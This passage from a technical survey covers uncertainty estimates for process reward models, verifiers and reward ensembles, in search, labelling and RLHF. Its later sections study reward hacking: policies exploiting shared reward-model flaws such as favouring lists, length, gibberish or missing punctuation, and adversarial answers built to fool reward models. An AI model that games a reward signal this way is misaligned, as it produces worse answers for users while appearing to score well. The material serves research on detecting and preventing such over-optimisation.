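Weaker verifiers approved nearly everything. If one step in five is wrong, Claude Sonnet 4's rates imply that 85% of its mistakes are missed errors. In the test of CoT Entropy on familiar mathematics, by contrast, about 85% of the judge's mistakes were false alarms. An AUROC measured on one kind of mistake is weak evidence of how well uncertainty predicts the other, so CoT Entropy's good result may not hold on frontier mathematics.

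Models show a similar bias when they judge the individual steps of agents that use tools. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), even the strongest models labelled too many steps as correct. Steps that call a search engine or edit a file differ from mathematical steps in both form and subject, so a verifier's uncertainty may be high on all of them, whether or not the step is correct.

A PRM can also be biased in the other direction, towards finding errors in sound solutions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) tests PRMs on MMLU-Pro-CoT, which contains solutions in 14 subjects, including law, health and engineering. A four-billion-parameter PRM trained on step labels from the same data set located the first error in 77% of faulty solutions but recognised only 36% of sound ones as error-free. Its F1 was 49, even though its training data included similar questions. A version trained without step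 labels reached an F1 of 46.

When a verifier checks a solution step by step, one false alarm makes the whole solution count as faulty. A verifier that wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps would pass only 35% of sound ten-step solutions if its mistakes were independent. An uncertainty estimate could help by identifying which rejections are doubtful. But lowering the score of every uncertain step would add more false alarms.

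These results concern the verdicts and do not test any uncertainty estimate. Direct evidence on uncertainty in new domains is limited and mixed. The small heads that read a policy's internal states found wrong steps in planning problems about as well as much larger PRMs. But the linear probe on a judge's internal states ranked mistakes on JudgeBench little better than stated confidence did. BayesianPRM's error histograms show that its mistakes grow on unfamiliar problems, but they do not show whether its heads disagreed more on the worst ones.

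BetaPRM's results on human step labels only partly test whether uncertainty predicts errors, because Li and colleagues scored each step by its mean minus half its standard deviation. F1 was hardly higher than for a standard PRM. Either the standard deviation did not identify wrong steps, or the mean already contained most of that information. Comparing the AUROC of the standard deviation alone with that of $\mu(1-\mu)$ would distinguish these explanations.

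An uncertainty estimate validated on mathematics may not find mistakes in code, agent tasks or long reasoning traces. With long traces, the number of steps can also overstate how much a test set measures. If each trace has one main misunderstanding, 10,000 steps from 50 traces contain only about 50 independent mistakes.

### Why confident mistakes remain

Even a good estimate will assign low uncertainty to some wrong scores, and reading those examples usually suggests a cause. Different causes need different remedies, so the developer should identify the cause before changing the method.

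Errors that all ensemble members share are the easiest to test for. The developer can score the ensemble's confident mistakes with a verifier built on a different pretrained model. If this verifier rejects most of them, the original members probably share a weakness from pretraining, and adding the new verifier to the ensemble would help. If it makes the same mistakes, the cause may be in the training data that both used.

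Under label bias, a verifier learns to predict its labels correctly, but the labels measure the wrong thing. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to a flawed step, and 14 of 16 new rollouts from that step reach the right answer. The score accurately estimates the probability of success but misjudges whether the step is correct. A posterior over the verifier's parameters should not be wide here, because the data support the score. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* found that the scores of two PRMs still depended mostly on the final outcome, which suggests that this problem is common. Correcting it requires labels that have the intended meaning.

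For feature collapse, Razin and colleagues provide a useful calculation. Suppose a reward model has a linear head on frozen features. One training comparison, with embeddings $h^+$ and $h^-$ for the preferred and the rejected answer, changes the reward of a new answer with embedding $h$ by

$$\eta\,\sigma(r^- - r^+)\; h^\top (h^+ - h^-),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the current rewards. The change depends on the new answer only through its embedding, so training the head cannot separate two answers that share one.

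The same property explains why explicit reward models handled paraphrases well. The network maps two wordings of one answer to similar embeddings, so what the model learns from one also applies to the other. Collapse occurs when the network also maps answers with an important difference to similar embeddings, such as two proofs, one of which is missing a condition.

A developer can test for collapse by training a new linear classifier on the frozen embeddings, with correct labels for steps from the unfamiliar subject. If the classifier separates right from wrong steps on held-out questions, the embeddings contain the distinction and the original head failed to learn it. More labels from that subject would be enough to retrain the head. If the classifier fails, the distinction may be missing from the embeddings or in a form that a linear classifier cannot use, and the developer has to train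 deeper layers or use another model.

### What generalisation bounds assume

Some theoretical work tries to guarantee a verifier's performance on new tasks without testing it on them. In *VeriBound*, Rahman and Alsharari (2026) study PRMs trained on step labels from formal tools such as Z3, which checks logical formulas, and Isabelle, which checks proofs. These tools label steps automatically with few mistakes, but the PRM must then evaluate ordinary mathematics and other reasoning that the tools cannot check.

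Their bound is PAC-Bayesian, which means that it applies to a distribution over verifiers instead of a single one. Let $P$ be a distribution chosen before training and $Q$ one chosen after it. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ training steps,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{test error}] \le \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{training error}] + \Delta + D(1 + 2L) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(4\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}} + 2\mathfrak{R}_m.$$

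Here $\Delta$ is the share of training labels that are wrong, and $L$ measures how sharply the verifier's output can change with its input. $\mathfrak{R}_m$ measures how flexible the whole class of verifiers is. $D$ is the total-variation distance between the distributions of training and test steps, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

The proof treats the training steps as independent draws, although steps from the same solution depend on each other. It also accounts only for how the steps differ between the two settings, and assumes that the same step has the same label in both. The step "The two cases are equal by symmetry" can be correct in one problem and wrong in another, so this assumption is safe only if each step includes its full context.

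The distance $D$ is probably large in practice. If a classifier can tell training steps from test steps with accuracy $a$ on a balanced set, then $D$ is at least $2a - 1$. A classifier could probably distinguish Isabelle proofs from everyday reasoning with at least 95% accuracy, which would make $D$ at least 0.9. Even with $L = 0$, the bound would then allow an error rate above 90%. More training data reduces the square-root term and $\mathfrak{R}_m$, but not $\Delta$ or $D(1+2L)$.

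Rahman and Alsharari report much tighter values, but these contradict their formula. The formula adds $D$ to terms that cannot be negative, so for $D = 0.30$ the bound must be at least 0.30, but they report 0.252. They also give the PRM's average error as 21.4% in one comparison and 7.8% in another. The experiments therefore don't show that the bound is tight.

Even a valid and tight bound would not identify individual mistakes. Its left side averages over all test steps, and no term on its right side depends on the step being scored. If the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 20% on 1,000 steps, any 200 of them could be scored incorrectly. The variance of a step's score under $Q$ differs between steps, but the theorem does not establish whether that variance is higher on the mistakes.

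Prediction intervals can have the same limit. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, distinguish marginal coverage, which holds on average over inputs, from conditional coverage, which holds for each input. Intervals that contain the true reward 98% of the time on four fifths of inputs and 58% of the time on the rest have 90% marginal coverage.

Their method uses conformal prediction to calibrate predicted quantiles of the reward, which guarantees marginal coverage if the data are exchangeable. Their proof of conditional coverage also requires independent draws from one distribution, a reward distribution with a single peak, a growing calibration set, and predicted quantiles that approach the true ones. Neither guarantee applies if the policy has changed since calibration.

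## Using uncertainty to pick answers, guide search and choose labels

Whether a system should add a verifier's standard deviation to its mean score or subtract it depends on what the system does next. Suppose candidate A scores 0.80 with a deviation of 0.18, and candidate B scores 0.75 with a deviation of 0.04. Subtracting one deviation ranks B first, at 0.71 to A's 0.62, while adding one ranks A first, at 0.98 to B's 0.79.

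| Rule | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.80 | 0.75 | A |
| Mean minus one deviation | 0.62 | 0.71 | B |
| Mean plus one deviation | 0.98 | 0.79 | A |

A system that returns one answer should subtract the deviation from each answer's score, because an overrated answer goes straight to the user. A developer choosing what to label should favour a high deviation, because a label for A would probably improve the verifier more than a label for B. Search needs a balance between the two, because it has to keep good prefixes but can also try some doubtful ones.

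Published search methods therefore differ in whether they reward or penalize uncertainty. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) adds a bonus for uncertainty about the reward to encourage exploration. *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023) divides a state's value by its uncertainty, which favours safe choices. Division can rank a bad state too highly when its deviation is small. For example, a nearly hopeless prefix with a score of 0.10 and a deviation of 0.005 gets 20, ahead of B with 18.8 and A with 4.4.

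### Why best-of-N selects overestimates

Best-of-N favours overrated answers even if the verifier's errors average zero. If 16 answers all have a true quality of 0.50 and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the selected answer scores about 0.68 on average, because the highest of 16 such scores lies an average of 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 answers, the selected answer scores about 0.75 on average, although its true quality is still 0.50.

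M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse the case where true quality also varies. If quality $G$ and score $P$ are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the selected answer $i^*$ has expected quality

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{i^*}] = \rho\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i P_i\big].$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and 16 candidates, the winner's score is 1.77 standard deviations above average, but its quality is only 0.88 above. Such a verifier needs about 31 candidates to match a perfect verifier choosing from four. M and Karmakar also tested language-model judges on programming tasks, where running the code showed the true result. Prompting a language model to mislead the judge did not inflate the judge's scores, but selecting among honest samples produced gaps of 0.53 between score and result.

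In the normal model, quality keeps rising with the number of candidates, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. Quality falls only if some candidates have unusually large errors, and an uncertainty penalty could remove those candidates. If all candidates have the same deviation, subtracting it doesn't change which candidate is chosen. If the deviations differ but are unrelated to the actual errors, the penalty only adds noise. The penalty helps when error size varies among the answers to one question and the uncertainty tracks that variation.

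The right size of the penalty follows from a simple model. Suppose the answers to a question have normally distributed quality with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and each score $r_i$ equals the quality plus an independent normal error with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The expected quality given the score is

$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(r_i - m).$$

With $m = 0.50$ and $s = 0.15$, this gives 0.62 for candidate A and 0.73 for B, so B is the better choice even for someone who cares only about average quality. The correction grows with the distance between the score and the mean, so no fixed multiple of the standard deviation reproduces it exactly. If a verifier's mean score is already an accurate posterior mean, it includes this correction. The candidate with the highest mean is then the best choice on average, and a further penalty makes sense only for a user who wants to avoid risk. Yang and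 colleagues improved best-of-N by penalising the Laplace-LoRA variance, which suggests that the scores of ordinary reward models probably don't fully include the correction.

Agreement among the sampled answers can also help avoid choosing an answer that the PRM overrates. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, tested two ways to combine agreement with PRM scores. One returns the most common answer if at least half of the samples agree, and otherwise the answer with the highest PRM score. The other ranks each distinct answer by an equal mix of its vote share and its mean PRM score. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions, both methods beat majority voting and the PRM alone with every PRM tested. When GPT-4o wrote them, neither method beat the PRM alone in two settings where majority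 voting was much worse than the PRM.

### Scaling flaws of verifier-guided search

Beam search selects at every step, so it has many more chances than best-of-N to discard good candidates. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the policy writes each solution independently. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one final solution is correct. One verifier was an outcome-supervised value model (OVM), which predicts from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. The other was a PRM trained on step labels.

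Search did better than repeated sampling with few samples and worse with many. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 points with one sample and trailed by about 5 points with 32. The table shows search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points of coverage, on MATH problems of different difficulty. The policy and both verifiers started from DeepSeekMath 7B.

| Problems | OVM, 1 sample | OVM, 32 samples | PRM, 1 sample | PRM, 32 samples |
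|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 samples, leaving a level out of training made the loss 7 to 9 points larger for the OVM and 1 to 2 points larger for the PRM. The policy was also trained without that level, so the verifier may not account for the whole change. The comparison favors search in one respect, because search generates eight steps for every one it keeps and so uses roughly eight times as many tokens for the same number of finished solutions. On the other hand, coverage increases with variety, which is less useful to a system that must choose one answer at the end.

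To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined OVM-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 prefixes at each step. They completed every candidate prefix several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the system at some step generated valid prefixes but discarded all of them. This definition of valid is lenient, because with the 16 rollouts used for MATH, a prefix with a 5% chance of success counts as valid 56% of the time. Even a good verifier might discard such a prefix.

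In a more informative test, the system drew prefixes at random instead of keeping the top eight. Each prefix's probability was proportional to $e^{r/10}$, where $r$ is its score, so if scores lie between 0 and 1, the best candidate was at most 11% more likely to be drawn than the worst. This nearly random choice kept a valid prefix more often than the OVM's ranking did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of the two levels left out of training. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, still lists unreliable rewards among the main obstacles to tree search and notes that more rollouts can lower accuracy.

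### Value models that draw from a distribution

A follow-up by Yu, Li and Wang, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025), replaced the OVM's single score with a distribution. Its Ensemble++ head learns an average score and a set of components. To sample a score, the system draws a random vector, uses it to combine the components, and adds the result to the average. Each draw of the vector gives the scores of one plausible value model. The language model reads the prefix only once, however many draws the system makes.

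Group Thompson Sampling selects prefixes by drawing one plausible value model, keeping the prefix it scores highest, and repeating with new draws until the beam is full. A prefix's chance of selection therefore depends on its probability of being the best. If the scores of prefixes A and B are independent and normal, A scores higher than B in 61% of draws, whereas a ranking by mean would always put A first.

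In the paper's first version, from February 2025, the method reached 90.5% coverage on GSM8K with Mistral 7B and 16 samples, compared with 85.8% for ordinary guided search. With one sample, it reached 67.8%, compared with 75.4% for guided search, because a system with one path gains nothing from variety and should follow the best estimate. Part of the gain at 16 samples may come from randomness alone, since nearly random selection also helped in the earlier experiments. A control that adds the same amount of noise to every prefix would isolate the contribution of the uncertainty estimate.

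Ranking prefixes by an upper confidence bound, the mean plus a multiple of the deviation, did worse than ordinary guided search. Favoring uncertain options works when trying one soon reveals its true value. But in beam search the next score comes from the same verifier, which may keep overrating the same line of reasoning until the end. Yu and colleagues also state that using uncertainty was ineffective on MATH, where the scaling flaws were larger than on GSM8K.

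Other systems use uncertainty to decide where to use more samples or verifier passes, including BetaPRM's allocation rule, instance-adaptive sampling and the dropout-based tree search of Song and colleagues. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* reports a negative result. The researchers trained a separate model to predict when a PRM's scores were unreliable, and had the search try more continuations at uncertain points. The uncertainty model did well on held-out data similar to its training data. In search, however, the method only matched ordinary beam search on instruction-tuned models, and on reasoning models it did worse as compute grew. The paper attributes this to search reaching prefixes unlike the training data, where both the PRM and the uncertainty model fail. Uncertainty estimates meant for search should therefore be tested on held-out prefixes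 that the search selected.

### Choosing which solutions to label

A poor uncertainty estimate does less damage when a developer uses it to choose which solutions to label, because it wastes some of the labelling budget but doesn't lead to wrong answers being returned. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM with several heads on one network, each regularised towards its random starting weights. The PRM scores the steps in each batch of unlabelled solutions, and only the uncertain solutions are labelled. A solution counts as uncertain if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the mean score lies between 0.05 and 0.95 or the standard deviation across heads exceeds 0.005. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then labels the whole solution, and the PRM trains on it. The low standard-deviation threshold suggests that heads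 on a shared network agree closely.

With half the labels from a pool of 100,000 solutions, the method matched training on the full pool, reaching an F1 of 67.3 on ProcessBench. That was 3.3 points higher than training on the same number of randomly chosen solutions. Duan and colleagues call a mean score near 0.5 aleatoric uncertainty, but a step's correctness is not random, so such a score also reflects what the PRM hasn't learned. Using both the mean and the disagreement worked better than using either alone, which suggests that disagreement contains some information beyond the score. With disagreement alone, adding heads improved results up to about 32 heads.

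They then applied the trained PRM to 1.06 million new solutions and labelled only the 563,000 it was uncertain about, leaving 47% unlabelled. The resulting PRM scored 75.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, at an estimated 6% of that model's labelling cost. Most of the reduction in cost comes from a less expensive labelling method. Labelling the whole pool with the same method would have cost about 11% as much as labelling for the Qwen model, so selecting solutions by uncertainty roughly halved the cost. In a control experiment, 256,000 of the selected solutions gave consistently better results than 256,000 drawn at random from the whole pool, even though about half of the random draw would also have been selected.

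Earlier results for reward models were less encouraging. Gleave and Irving tried labelling the comparisons with the most disagreement, without success. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* also reports no significant gain from picking a random ensemble member and labelling the item it scored highest. Step labels may suit active learning better for two reasons. People often disagree about preferences, so many uncertain comparisons remain uncertain after labelling. A pool of mathematics solutions contains many easy ones that a partly trained PRM can safely skip.

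The method's weakness is that mistakes all heads confidently approve never get labelled. Where answers can be checked, the developer can look for such mistakes directly. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used a small PRM to score 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions it scored highest. A larger PRM supplied the labels in place of people. The paper estimates that this approach needed about 2.6 times less data than uniform labelling, although performance with the largest training set fell slightly below the trend. Repeatedly retraining the small PRM during the process was unstable and brought no improvement.

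M and Karmakar found a similar advantage in an artificial programming language, where running a program gives its true label. Labelling the candidates that the verifier scored highest was about ten times as efficient as random labelling and clearly better than labelling the most uncertain ones. A developer who wants a PRM for selection could therefore split the labelling budget between uncertain solutions and top-scoring ones. The developer would still need a separate random sample for testing and calibration, because mistakes are probably more common among the selected solutions than in ordinary use.

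### Locating errors with the policy's entropy

Han and colleagues reduce the number of rollouts needed for labels by using the uncertainty of the policy that wrote the solutions, rather than that of a reward model or verifier. For each question, they keep the two most uncertain correct solutions and the six most uncertain incorrect ones. They label every step of a correct solution positive. In an incorrect solution, they check steps by running rollouts from them, in order of how sharply uncertainty rises at each step, with the sharpest rise first. They stop when the success rate from a step, weighted by the perplexity of the rollouts, is lower than the rate from the question alone. They label that step and all steps later in the solution negative.

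The comparison method finds the first error by binary search. The table shows what each method needed to label the same 1,500 solutions, 1,040 of which were incorrect.

| | Binary search | Entropy-guided | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps checked | 3,144 | 1,498 | 52% |
| Rollouts | 104,980 | 69,250 | 34% |
| Generated tokens | 36.4 million | 21.8 million | 40% |

A PRM trained on 40,000 entropy-guided examples had a ProcessBench F1 of 40.3, compared with 40.7 for one trained on the same solutions with first-error labels. The method saved a good deal of computation with little loss of quality, but the saving may come mostly from accepting any step at or after the error, instead of locating the first one, and not from using entropy. Suppose the error in a ten-step solution is at step 3 and the policy does not recover, so every later step also fails the check. The search skips step 1, so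 eight of the remaining nine steps would end the search, and checking them in random order would take only 1.1 checks on average.

As the paper gives it, the entropy formula divides each token's probability by the sum of the probabilities of all tokens in the passage, then takes the entropy of the results. This measures length more than confidence. Twenty tokens give $\log 20 = 3.0$ whether their probabilities are all 0.99 or all 0.30, while fifty tokens with equal probabilities give 3.9. A developer adopting the method should compare it with choosing the longest solutions and steps, and with the average negative log-probability per token.

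### Abstaining and passing cases on

A system can accept the verifier's verdict when the uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise abstain or pass the case to a stronger checker. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a language-model judge that is too uncertain searches the web for evidence and judges again. If it is still too uncertain, a person reviews the case.

Setting the threshold requires labelled cases and a decision about which error rate to limit. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) limits the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly. Its method, conformal risk control, sets the threshold by the same counting rule as CROP, but counts wrong answers instead of solutions with an error among the kept steps. But if the system answers only 40% of cases, a 5% error rate over all cases means that 12.5% of its answers are wrong.

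*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* instead limits the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives, with a chosen level of confidence. This takes more labels. Suppose the limit is 5% and the confidence level is 95%. If the judge gives verdicts on 300 calibration cases and 6 are wrong, an exact binomial calculation puts its error rate below about 3.9%, so the threshold passes. Even with no mistakes, the judge would need at least 59 verdicts to pass. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes will sometimes choose one that passed by luck. To guard against this, they can decide in advance to test thresholds from strictest to loosest and stop at the first failure.

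A stricter confidence threshold can make the accepted verdicts less accurate. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that this cannot happen if the verifier's confidence is calibrated. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) shows that a weaker condition is enough: the error rate in any lower band of confidence must be at least as high as the error rate among the cases above it. Confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs can break both conditions. Suppose a verifier is very confident on 500 unfamiliar cases and wrong on 30% of them, and less confident on 500 familiar cases and wrong on 5%. Accepting every verdict gives an error rate of 17.5%, while accepting only the more confident half raises it to 30%.

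Passing uncertain cases to a stronger checker helps only if it makes fewer mistakes on them than the verifier does, and these cases are harder than average. Suppose a verifier makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and 60 of them are in the 200 most uncertain cases. If the stronger checker gets 15% of those 200 wrong, the total falls to 70 mistakes. If it gets 30% wrong, it makes 60 mistakes, as many as the verifier did, so the extra computation achieves nothing. The other 40 mistakes are in the 800 cases that the stronger checker never sees, so the developer should also send it a small random sample of those cases to estimate how common such mistakes are.

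## Training a model against an uncertain verifier

Best-of-N and search choose among answers from a fixed policy, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy, and each update builds on the previous one. If the verifier overrates some kind of answer, the policy learns to produce more of it, so the verifier scores more answers that are unlike its training data and that it tends to overrate. Subtracting an uncertainty estimate from the score does not stop this, because training then favours answers that have high scores and underestimated uncertainty.

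Most methods limit the movement with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{with solution} \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two answers are equally good and the verifier overrates one of them by one point. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the overrated answer against the other by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so an answer too rare to appear among 16 samples can become the policy's most common answer.

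### The shape of over-optimisation

Measuring this effect with people would take new human judgements at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of them. The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

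$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-N, the score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is back at the start at 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

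Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons raised the gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty acted like early stopping. With it, the policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

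### Three ways to combine an ensemble's scores

With $K$ reward models, the policy can be trained on their mean score, on the lowest score, or on the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k, \qquad \min_k r_k, \qquad \bar r - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2.$$

The table compares them for four answers scored by five members, with $\lambda = 0.5$. It assumes that the members' scores share a zero point.

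| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.49 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.72 |
| D | 3.4, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.50 |

Among A, B and C, A has the highest mean score, B has the highest minimum score, and C has the highest score after the variance penalty. If D is added, it wins under every objective. None of these objectives protects against D if it is a poor answer that all five members overrate.

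*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three objectives from one formula. It imagines an adversary who may shift probability towards the lower plausible rewards, at a price $\tau$ per unit of KL divergence. The resulting reward is

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-r_k/\tau}\Big).$$

A very large $\tau$ gives the mean, and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the rewards are normally distributed, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. The paper proposes setting $\tau$ equal to the policy's KL coefficient $\beta$, so that the variance coefficient $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ needs no tuning.

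With few members and a small $\beta$, this rule can score an answer far too low. At $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 5 and answer A gets $3 - 5 \times 4 = -17$, although no member scores it below −1 and the exact formula gives −0.84.

### Conservative objectives against a gold model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the three objectives with Gao and colleagues' design. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. They used both clean labels and a version with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among people. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

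In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, using the ensemble's lowest score or a variance penalty did not lead to over-optimisation, but using the ensemble's mean score did when the labels were noisy. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

Over-optimisation was harder to remove in reinforcement learning, for which Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which updates the policy in many small steps. The two conservative objectives reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed it without a notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, removing it took a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably.

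One of the PPO runs used $\lambda = 0.1$ with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the proposed rule would give $\lambda = 50$. Results changed little over a range of $\lambda$, so a developer can probably set $\lambda$ independently of the KL coefficient and start with a low value.

With noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy evidently moves towards answers on which the members disagree. The small growth under the penalty is weaker evidence, because the penalty lowers the variance directly, and a policy can also lower it by moving towards answers that all the members overrate.

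### Errors that every member shares

Randomly flipped labels are a mild test for an ensemble because they do not push all its members towards the same mistake. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences for summaries of Reddit posts and for assistant dialogues, plus a third task on factual consistency. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

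The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But on both preference tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same selected answers.

The researchers therefore compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds against ensembles of five that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected summary beat one from the starting policy. At the largest size, the win rate was 90% with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% with a single reward model. The ensemble figures use the mean of the five scores. Using the lowest score generally did worse than the alternatives.

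In reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was most common with single reward models and still frequent with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. When the members had different pretraining seeds, it appeared only for the smallest reward models. A prompted language model not trained on these preferences served as a second judge and found more over-optimisation than the larger reward model did. A developer should therefore not rely on a judge trained on the same preferences as the verifier.

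Even in the best ensembles, the members shared errors. About 8% of the dialogue answers in the preference data contained lists, and the share was the same for preferred and rejected answers. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers contained lists. For summaries, people had preferred slightly longer texts, and training doubled the length of the policy's summaries. On the factual task, all the members rewarded short summaries that left out numbers.

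*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, independent errors average out and the trained policy converges. If the ensemble members share a bias, the policy converges to the one that is best under their biased mean reward.

### Searching for answers on which reward models disagree

A developer can also use disagreement to find errors before the policy does. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to write answers that one reward model, the target, scores highly and another scores very low. Its reward is

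$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),$$

and lower than that otherwise. $R_1$ is the target, $T(x)$ is the average score that it gives to ordinary answers to the prompt, and $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12. The large $\lambda$ keeps the search away from good answers that the two models merely like to different degrees.

The attack worked on large reward models. For a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, human judges rated the adversarial answer as worse in 100% of pairs, although the model ranked it higher. The figure was 83% for a Nemotron model with 70 billion parameters and 79% for one with 340 billion. Each model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model didn't penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion model gave high scores to answers without punctuation.

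The researchers then added about 1,000 adversarial answers to the training data, each paired with a good ordinary answer marked as preferred, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, although their best quality rose only slightly. The reward model's RewardBench score rose from 83.3 to 84.0, so a standard accuracy test would barely have shown the improvement. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

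Bukharin and colleagues also measured the correlation between uncertainty and the gold score, which was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on adversarial ones. They conclude that high uncertainty indicates a bad answer, but that penalizing it adds noise among ordinary answers, which are the majority early in training. The paper uses the same symbol for the disagreement between the models and for $R_1 - \lambda R_2$. If the correlations refer to $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, the −0.70 partly reflects how well the second model scores adversarial answers on its own.

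The search has the same limit as any ensemble, because it cannot find an answer that both models overrate.

### Recent uncertainty penalties

Newer methods still penalise uncertainty but estimate it differently. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) learns a distribution over rewards from ordinary preference pairs and measures uncertainty by how much the distributions of different answers overlap. Penalising this uncertainty let the policy improve for more steps, though its quality still fell eventually. The penalty also gave the highest win rate among the methods compared.

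*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) scales down a reward when the members of an ensemble disagree or when human raters do. Including the raters' disagreement makes the policy avoid answers that divide people, even when the average rating is known precisely. Discounting negative rewards requires care because halving −2 raises it to −1, which makes a bad answer look better.

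*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related approach that rewards a policy only for gains the reward model estimates with enough confidence. Other methods for agents apply uncertainty to individual steps. Some use the language model's own uncertainty as the reward, so a policy can learn to become confident without being correct.

### Training on step scores alone

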